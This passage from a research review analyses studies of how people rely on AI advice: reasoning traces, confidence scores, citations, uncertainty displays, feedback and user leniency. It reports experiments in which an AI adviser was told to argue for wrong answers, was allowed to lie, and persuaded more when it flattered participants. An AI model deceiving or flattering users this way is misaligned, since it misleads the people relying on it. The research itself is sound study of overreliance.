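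However, people more often missed errors when the verdict matched the label, and most people agreed with those verdicts anyway. They also missed more omissions, which had the least effect on agreement. If the groups were equal in size, these two facts alone would produce a gap in agreement of about 0.7 points, nearly all of the 0.78 that the researchers observed, but only about half of the 1.13-point gap in trust.

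Among people who saw the same kind of verdict and the same kind of error, catching the error seems to have had little to do with whether they agreed with the verdict, and more to do with whether they would trust the system in future. This makes sense, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and still be a reason to be wary of its source.

The paper's estimates of how often people missed an error and still relied on the AI are less dependable. For omissions, the rate is 27.5% in the main text. In the appendix, under the same definition, it is 42% when the verdict was correct and 35% when it was incorrect, which can't average to 27.5%.

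### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded by changing a few words. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version "definitely" and "without doubt". People reported an error 50% of the time with hedged wording, 47% with neutral and 41% with confident, but agreement and trust hardly changed.

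The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to notice flaws. But these percentages include clean reasoning, where any reported error was a false alarm. (The average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone was about 58%.) Some of the fall may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. They report that the effect was greatest for omissions, so confident wording probably did hide some real errors. It may also have made people less willing to report any error, real or not.

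### Readers with and without an opinion of their own

Each participant in the moral study judged only one verdict, so the study can't show whether some people are generally more trusting than others. Someone who missed an error may be an uncritical reader, or may have been given an unusually persuasive case. The correlation of 0.82 is between two ratings that each person gave, one after the other, about a single case, so it doesn't show that people who agree with one verdict tend to trust the next.

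The order of the questions may also have affected the results. Participants were asked about errors first, which suggested that there might be one, so they may have found more than they would in ordinary reading. Those who reported an error may then have lowered their other ratings to be consistent. In the exam study, participants judged the answer first and the reasoning last. In both studies, a wish to be consistent could have strengthened the link between their judgements of the reasoning and the conclusion.

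"Correct" also means different things for exam problems and moral judgements. An exam problem has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas a moral verdict counted as correct if it matched the annotators' label. Participants mostly shared the annotators' views, so the large effect of the verdict shows that people agreed with judgements like their own. That is weaker evidence that people can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones than recognising a correct physics answer is.

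These differences may explain why, in the exam study's trace group, opinions of the reasoning were closely tied to acceptance of the answer, while in the moral study they were hardly tied to agreement once the verdict is taken into account. Exam participants who couldn't solve a problem had little besides the trace to judge the answer by. People judging a moral verdict could compare it with their own opinion and accept or reject it whatever they thought of the argument.

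## Confidence scores, citations and other signs that users go by

When people can't check an answer themselves, they go by signs such as a confidence score, a list of sources, a confident tone or a reasoning trace. If they have nothing else to go on, their trust can track correctness only as well as those signs do.

Suppose an AI puts a "high confidence" label on 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A user who knows nothing about the subject accepts 90% of the answers with the label and 40% of those without it. She ends up accepting 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap comes from multiplying two differences:

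- Gap in acceptance = (share of right answers with the sign − share of wrong answers with the sign) × (acceptance with the sign − acceptance without it)

Both differences here are 0.5, and multiplying them gives a gap of 0.25, or 25 points. If she accepted every labelled answer and no others, the gap would be 50 points, the most she could achieve with this label. If the label appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, the gap would be zero however she used it.

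Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, created this situation in an experiment. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants had to say whether the AI was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. In the first ten trials, people whose AI gave higher scores to its right answers accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. For another group, the researchers reversed the scores, and people accepted 51% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones. (Participants got feedback after every trial, and many gradually learned to correct for misleading scores.)

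People usually have more than a confidence score to judge an answer by. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and that the effect of confidence depended on the quality of the explanation.

Some signs also help people check an answer. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it look more authoritative. A link can help users verify an answer if they open it, but if they don't, it can only make the answer look more authoritative.

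### Calibrated and miscalibrated confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. If the scores are calibrated, 45 answers in the first group and 30 in the second are right. If only 35 answers (70%) in the first group are right, the AI is overconfident in that group.

A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to accept. An AI that is right 75% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a score of 75%. Conversely, an AI that gave every right answer 60% and every wrong one 50% would be badly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern could make perfect decisions. Calibration matters most to users who take the scores at face value. In one of Li and Steyvers' groups, the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well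 as usual but were all too high, and people initially accepted 62% of wrong answers instead of 48%.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently. It calls the confidence on a single answer well calibrated if it is high and the answer is right, or low and the answer is wrong. In the study, 184 people tried 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was well calibrated on eight puzzles, miscalibrated on seven and medium on the other five.

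People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with well-calibrated confidence and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence. Every participant saw both kinds, so the comparison is between two sets of puzzles, not two groups of people or two AI systems.

The paper also gives the odds that people rejected right advice or gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Read as ordinary odds, its figures translate roughly as follows:

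| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, AI right: corrected the answer | 65% | 14% |
| First answer right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer | 32% | 12% |

High confidence from the AI made people more than twice as likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. Low confidence also led them to ignore most of its help when it was right.

The change in accuracy understates the harm from confident wrong advice. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by misleading people who started with the right answer, and people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. On easier questions, more people would start with the right answer, so wrong advice could lower accuracy further.

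Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. One sign of this is that people gave up right answers least often when the AI expressed medium confidence (about 7% of the time). If they were simply going by the label, that rate should fall between the rates for high and low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people could partly sense when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, because they rated well-calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation may be that more of the well-calibrated advice was labelled high-confidence. People rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87, so a gap of this size would arise if five of the eight well-calibrated labels and three of the seven miscalibrated ones were high.

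### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five per answer. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed its web address only when participants moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant links from a Google search, and others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

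Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but by only about 0.13 points if it was random.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but they don't report a statistical test of that 0.13-point difference. Individual ratings varied so much that the difference would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points even if all the ratings were independent. They weren't independent, because each person gave ten.

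The design gives a better reason to believe the conclusion. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, about 10%. Unless it is checked, a random citation looks the same as a relevant one, so if relevant citations raise trust in unchecked answers, random ones should too.

This also casts doubt on the 0.27-point penalty for random citations. People checked only about a tenth of the answers, so if the penalty came from those alone, trust in them would have to fall by nearly three points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, much less than one point below the average for answers with citations. People's trust in later answers also didn't fall noticeably after they checked a random citation. The penalty may therefore mostly reflect chance differences between the people in each group.

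Participants chose whether to check each answer, and they trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. In a caption, Ding and colleagues describe checking as decreasing trust, but people may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Their theory favours that explanation, since it treats trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. They also didn't record whether the answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether citations helped people trust the correct ones.

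A larger experiment by Li and Aral (2025), reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, gives firmer evidence about bad citations. They showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults, Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. Colouring the text to show the AI's confidence level lowered trust, even when some of the colouring indicated high confidence.

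### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether the answers were correct. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and noticed that explanations, sources and contradictions influenced whether people relied on an answer. They then tested these features in a controlled experiment with 308 people.

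Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

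| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last row follows from the first two.

Explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. Sources were therefore the more useful sign, but people who saw them still accepted 68% of wrong answers. Their final answers were only slightly more accurate than the 50% they would have scored by accepting everything.

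People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which intuition misleads people, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible. Because the questions were chosen this way, the acceptance rates are a poor guide to how often people would accept answers to ordinary questions.

The benefit of sources was greatest when people opened them, which they did in about 26% of cases. (In the think-aloud study, people did so 64% of the time, probably because a researcher was watching.)

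| | No sources shown | Sources shown, none opened | At least one source opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 73% | 75% | 82% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 76% | 63% |

People who opened a source were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while those who didn't accepted both about equally often. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. The sources were also all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. People who opened an invented source would not get this benefit, and Li and Aral's results suggest that such a source would still increase trust among those who never opened it.

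Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own figures were about 213 million people for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, or about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't, compared with about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem mainly to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect.

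This comparison is weaker than the others because it is between different questions, only three of which had self-contradictory explanations. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so we can't tell whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers. The 69.7% is still striking because the contradictory explanations contained the facts needed to see that the answer was wrong.

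The length of an explanation may be a particularly poor sign that an AI answer is correct. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling which were correct.

### How overreliance can fall without better judgement

Designers can also add signs meant to make people more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three with 400 people, who answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice equally often. One group saw ordinary advice, and the others saw one of these versions:

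- **Disclaimer.** Every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify it.
- **Highlighting.** Red shading marked words that the model had been unsure about choosing.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

Bo and colleagues conclude that these interventions reduce overreliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when people reject more advice overall, correct advice as well as wrong advice.

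In one task, people estimated the number of beans in a jar. If we count any move towards the AI's estimate as following it, people who saw ordinary advice followed 91% of helpful advice and 85% of unhelpful advice. With the implicit answer, the figures were 67% and 57%. Overreliance fell by 28 points, but people also ignored far more helpful advice, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed (d' went from about 0.30 to 0.26). They may have followed less advice simply because they were unwilling to do the last step of the calculation.

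The other task used logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and its last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
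| Discrimination (d') | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Highlighting lowered the share of wrong advice that people followed by 18 percentage points and the share of right advice by 14, so it mostly made people stricter about following any advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice followed by the share of wrong advice followed. This ratio tends to rise when people become stricter, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. It rose from 1.17 with ordinary advice to 1.35 with highlighting, and it would have risen to about 1.27 if people had only become stricter.

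The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio, raising it to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The same disclaimer appeared on right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show people which advice to reject. People spent little extra time on the advice, which suggests the disclaimer didn't make them read more carefully either. The improvement may well be due to chance, because it didn't recur in the bean task and the researchers ran dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number.

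Highlighting might have failed because it was a weak sign of errors. It marked words the model had given a low probability, below about 61% for light shading and 37% for dark. A model can give a low probability to a word in a correct statement because several synonyms would fit, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false statement.

### Uncertainty about answers, steps and words

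Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step could be a compromise between a single score, which may be too crude, and shaded words, which may be too hard to interpret. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared all three with a display that showed no uncertainty. In the study, 192 people, 48 per display, answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI whose answers were wrong half the time. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

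| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Correct final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading individual words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six points. None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy or the gap between how often they accepted right answers and wrong ones. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their final answers.

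These results don't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in other ways. The model stated its own uncertainty about the whole answer and about each step, whereas the shading came from word probabilities. One display was a bar, another was a diagram and the third was coloured text.

The researchers also write that they balanced the questions by correctness and amount of uncertainty. If they mean that right and wrong answers had similar uncertainty, the displays carried almost no information about which answers were right, so no level of detail could have helped.

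The level of detail did affect how often people checked. Those who saw uncertainty for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw none. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may rely on such a display instead of checking. But people who saw the step-by-step display searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right, so most of the reduction seems to have been on correct answers.

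Even this well-directed searching didn't reduce the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The questions may have been too hard for people without medical training to settle with a web search. One participant who reported verifying carefully and being very confident got half the answers right.

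## Repeated conversations with and without feedback

People who can't check an AI's answer when they get it may still find out later whether it was right. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on removing a stain, for example, soon sees whether it worked. Feedback like this could gradually make people's trust better match how often the system is right, but for many questions it comes late or never.

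*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, tests how much feedback matters in four experiments.

### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The right answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. The researchers wanted questions that people often get wrong, and in the first experiment participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

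Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none. The researchers call these advisers helpful, mixed and unhelpful. They measured the effect of this track record in the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, so even a "helpful" adviser could be wrong.

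The adviser succeeded if the participant then chose its answer. Because people sometimes change an answer they are unsure of regardless of advice, the researchers compared the adviser's success with a chance rate of (100% − confidence) ÷ 2. This formula gives a 40% chance of switching for someone who was 20% confident and a 0% chance for someone who was certain.

In the groups with feedback, the screen showed the correct answer after each conversation, so participants could work out whether the adviser had been right. The other groups went straight to the next conversation.

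### What feedback changed

The table shows how often people followed the adviser in the fifth conversation.

| | Right in all four so far | Right in two | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure of own answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure of own answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, sure of own answer | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, sure of own answer | 38% | – | 48% |

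When people received feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but the record made no detectable difference when they received none. The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be chance (p = 0.35), and the researchers don't treat it as real. The third experiment is the stronger test because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two took place at different times.

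In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had most confidently answered correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. All four percentages for that experiment are therefore rates of overreliance. With feedback, participants accepted the wrong answer less often from an adviser that had been wrong before (21%, compared with 48% without feedback) but more often from one that had been right (67%, compared with 38%). Averaged over the two kinds of adviser, they accepted it about equally often with feedback (44%) and without (43%).

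Feedback helped people judge how reliable the adviser was overall, but not whether a particular answer was correct. Knowing an adviser's record is still useful in ordinary life, where a good record usually predicts good advice, though the researchers deliberately removed that link in their study. But it doesn't help people notice when a system that is nearly always right makes a mistake.

In the first experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was right for about half of the participants, so right and wrong advice can be compared. Participants followed wrong advice 82% of the time and right advice 76% of the time, but the difference was not significant. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

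People whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its advice on the fifth question.

### Learning from the conversations alone

People without feedback did resist some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when an adviser disagreed with them, they followed the always-right adviser 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53% of the time. A similar gap appeared in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, so it probably came from the arguments. But by the fifth conversation, the two advisers were equally persuasive.

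Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

The design also gave participants very little evidence of whether an adviser was helpful. The first four conversations covered two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. The helpful adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two incorrect ones, and the unhelpful adviser did the reverse. Either adviser therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice, on answers the participant felt about equally sure of.

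This is unusual. When people's confident answers are mostly right, an adviser that is often wrong will keep contradicting things they know, so they can tell it is unreliable without feedback. Here, participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The researchers acknowledge that balancing agreement and disagreement may have blocked this way of learning, which people had used in an earlier experiment with human advisers. Their result is therefore good evidence about questions where intuition misleads people, but weaker evidence about subjects that users partly know.

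### Bare hints and human advisers

About half of the participants in the third experiment saw a single message stating the adviser's answer, with no reasons, instead of having a conversation. In the fifth round, participants who got feedback followed this hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% of the time if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

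Conversations were much more persuasive than hints (42% compared with 17% overall), but a good record seems to have helped both. It multiplied the odds of success by about eight for conversations and five for hints, which was not a significant difference. People may have learned to rely on the adviser's answer as they would on any other sign of the right one, without forming a special bond with a conversational partner. However, a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, suggested that the record mattered more in conversations (p = 0.049).

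The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. All 263 decision-makers were recruited online and got feedback. Some talked to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and others to a fellow participant whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which they and the adviser agreed from the start. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, they adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

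In the fifth conversation, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. The human advisers may have gained little from a good record because they couldn't explain the answers they had to defend. Nearly half the time they were arguing against their own first answer, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The study compared a fluent AI with people who had no special knowledge, so it doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust experts.

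### Arguing for true and false answers

If true claims are easier to defend, conversation could help people tell right answers from wrong ones. To test this, the researchers pooled the AI conversations from all four experiments, keeping those in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and its record didn't determine whether it was right. People followed right advice 81% of the time and wrong advice 71% of the time, which corresponds to a RAIR of 0.81, an RSR of 0.29 and a d' of about 0.3.

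Correct advice won people over more often than wrong advice, but the gap depended on how confident they were in their first answer. It was an estimated one percentage point or so at 50% confidence and 17 points at 90%. The gap widened mostly because confident people who had started with the right answer were harder to mislead. Wrong advice won over an estimated 82% of those who started out right at 50% confidence and 60% at 90%. The gap is therefore small for people who consult an AI because they don't know the answer.

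Part of the advantage may also have come from the AI conceding. It conceded in 8% of conversations when arguing for a false answer, compared with one of 1,467 conversations when arguing for a true one. On the sourdough question, it conceded in 54% of the conversations where it had to defend the wrong day. Few conversations in the combined analysis ended this way, but without them the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

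Most AI errors are ordinary mistakes. Unlike the adviser in these experiments, a chatbot that makes one has no instruction to defend it, and may correct itself when the user objects. The participants also earned nothing extra for right answers, so they may have argued less than someone with a real decision to make. The adviser was more successful when its opening message flattered the participant, and less successful with people who enjoy effortful thinking, but neither finding comes from random assignment.

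### Whether trust is lost but not gained

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The 83% success rate in the first conversations with GPT-5 clearly shows the high start, but the evidence that a good record does not increase trust is weaker.

In the first experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, people followed the helpful adviser 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the unhelpful adviser, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Each figure comes from only about 20 people. In the fourth experiment, the rise for the helpful AI, from 83% to 90%, was not significant. But the adviser was right more often in the first conversations than in the fifth, which made the starting figure too high. A fairer comparison gives a rise from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), though with another adjustment the rise is not significant.

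People who already follow an adviser four times in five have little room to follow it more. Five short conversations in one sitting also can't show how trust changes over months of use.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each did 30 tasks with an AI, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, they gave the same rating as before.

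This looks like a failure to learn, but often the rating should barely have moved. The researchers compared people's ratings with a standard formula for learning from evidence:

- New belief = (weight × opening belief + number of right answers) ÷ (weight + number of answers seen)

The weight is the number of past answers the opening belief counts as. If someone starts at 80% with a weight of 10, one right answer should raise the rating to about 82% and one wrong answer should lower it to about 73%. Few people would bother to report a two-point change, and people were indeed more likely to change their rating when the result surprised them.

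On average, ratings changed about half as much as the formula recommends. When ratings did change, they changed by close to the recommended amount. Biswas and colleagues warn that this second result doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly, because it excludes every case in which the rating stayed the same. Someone's opinion may also have shifted slightly even if their rating didn't change.

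### Confident errors in a betting game

An earlier experiment, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), tested how long the effect of a few bad errors lasts. Participants judged a simulated AI's answers to 60 made-up questions. The questions had no real answers to look up, so participants could rely only on the AI's confidence score. They said whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result.

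For the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right. Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong but shown with high confidence. Other groups saw between one and nine of these confident errors. The table shows how people did on the last 20 questions, long after the confident errors had stopped, and how much they earned per question from question 19 onwards.

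| Confident errors | Average bet | Correct judgements | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

After five errors, people bet less for the rest of the game. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the recovery as very slow, but this group's bets showed no sign of it. By the end, though, people's judgements were almost as accurate as the control group's. The paper also reports a wider gap, with 89% of judgements correct in the control group and 78% after five errors, but those figures probably include the five misleading questions.

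Participants bet on their own judgement, so the bets don't purely measure trust in the AI's answers. Someone who was sure that an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents. A lower bet therefore shows that a participant had less faith in their ability to judge the AI from its confidence score. That caution was reasonable, because nobody had told participants that the confident errors were over, and it cost them money only because the errors didn't return.

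In another version of the game, which mixed maths and trivia, the AI's confident errors on one subject lowered people's bets on both, though by less on the subject without errors. People partly learned where the AI was weak, but they also trusted it less overall.

Users can also give feedback to the system by correcting its mistakes. Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, reports that on tasks with an objectively right answer, correcting the system lowered people's trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy. This happened whether or not the system improved in response, so trust could fall while accuracy rose.

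### Worse advice that people could judge for themselves

In the betting game, people could discover errors only through feedback. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) studied 131 people who could partly judge the advice for themselves. Participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones, first without help and then, in a later session, with advice they believed came from an AI.

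The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72. The paper mentions no feedback on the images with advice, although people who sorted shapes had first practised with feedback.

The paper contradicts itself about what happened to trust. According to the abstract, people's reported trust rose and their distrust fell after the advice got worse. According to the results section, discussion and conclusion, trust fell and distrust rose, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. In a later dissertation, Peters (2025), *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, the first author repeats that trust fell.

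Trust more likely fell than rose, since the paper's detailed discussion and the dissertation both describe a fall. However, the published coefficients would indicate a rise if the paper lists the comparison correctly, so confirming the direction would require the original ratings. Either way, the average change was less than one point on a seven-point scale.

If trust did fall, the Paderborn results agree with the betting game, and there is no difference for feedback to explain. If it rose, a lack of feedback would be a poor explanation, because people could often tell that the advice was wrong. They accepted 86% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice. When the advice contradicted the answer they had given in the first session, they switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong. (One table in the paper has these last figures in the wrong columns, but another has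 them the right way round.)

The Paderborn participants probably rejected so much more wrong advice than the students who talked to GPT-4.5 without feedback because they were better at their task to begin with. Working alone, they sorted the images with an average d' of about 0.95, equivalent to roughly 68% correct, whereas the students' first answers were no better than guesses. The Paderborn participants also saw far more advice, and it came without persuasive arguments.

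Once the advice improved, participants sorted the images as well as they had before it got worse, and they reported using the advice as much as at the start. If the paper's main account is right, they did this even though they still trusted the advice less.

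## Whether trusting AI is a disposition separate from competence

Given the same advice, some people accept far more of it than others. They may be more trusting, or they may be worse at spotting errors. We can't tell which from a positive correlation between accepting wrong intermediate results and accepting wrong final answers, because either difference would produce it.

Imagine two groups of three users, each of whom treats the AI's steps and final answers alike. Grace, Hugo and Iris are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones but differ in how readily they accept outputs in general. Jonas, Kira and Leo are equally lenient but differ in how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones.

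| | Wrong steps accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace (strict) | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| Hugo | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| Iris (lenient) | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| Jonas (skilled) | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| Kira | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| Leo (unskilled) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In both groups, accepting wrong steps correlates perfectly with accepting wrong answers. The figures for wrong outputs are identical, so a researcher who recorded only those could not tell that Iris needs to be warier and Leo needs to learn the subject.

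### A test that separates the two

The two groups differ in the last column. Users who accept more wrong answers also accept more right ones among Grace, Hugo and Iris, but fewer among Jonas, Kira and Leo. Researchers can therefore correlate the two acceptance rates across users. A positive correlation suggests that users differ in leniency, and a negative one suggests that they differ in competence.

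Real users differ in both ways, and the sign then depends on which difference is larger. If we convert the acceptance rates with the z function used for d', the relation is exact:

- Covariance of the two converted rates = variance of c − ¼ × variance of d'

The correlation is positive when the standard deviation of people's thresholds is more than half the standard deviation of their discrimination. It can be zero even when people differ in both, because the two kinds of difference can cancel out.

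Even a clear positive result would show only how lenient people were during one experiment. To call leniency a disposition, we also need evidence that it correlates with something lasting, such as a person's general attitude to automated systems, which researchers measure with propensity-to-trust questionnaires.

### The test applied to fact-checking

He and colleagues don't report how many right and wrong verdicts each participant accepted in their fact-checking experiment, but two of their published scores contain the answer. Everyone judged the same ten claims, and the AI was right on seven, so:

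- Agreement with the AI = (right verdicts accepted + wrong verdicts accepted) ÷ 10
- Team performance = (right verdicts accepted + 3 − wrong verdicts accepted) ÷ 10

If people who accept more correct AI verdicts also accept more wrong ones, the two counts add up in the agreement score but partly cancel out in the performance score, so agreement will vary more from person to person than performance. If people differ mainly in competence, performance will vary more.

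The standard deviation was 0.14 for agreement and 0.12 for performance, which implies a correlation of very roughly 0.15 between accepting right verdicts and accepting wrong ones. This is weak evidence of a general leniency toward the AI's verdicts. The standard deviations were equal in two of the four groups, and agreement varied more in the other two.

If each person's ten decisions had been unrelated to one another, both scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.12, given how hard each claim was. Agreement varied slightly more than that, so some people consistently sided with the AI more than others. Performance varied no more than that, so the ten claims revealed almost no consistent differences in how accurate people were.

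### Propensity to trust and self-rated expertise

He and colleagues also asked participants about their propensity to trust and their knowledge of language models. Someone inclined to trust AI should more often take its advice when it is right (a higher RAIR) and give up a right answer when it is wrong (a lower RSR). Someone who is bad at judging advice should score low on both. The table compares the correlations for the two questionnaire measures with those for accuracy on sub-facts, a direct measure of skill available only for the two step-by-step groups.

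| Correlation with | Propensity to trust | Self-rated expertise with language models | Accuracy on sub-facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust in the AI | 0.73 | 0.25 | – |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| RAIR | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| RSR | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Team performance | −0.08 | −0.16 | 0.48 |

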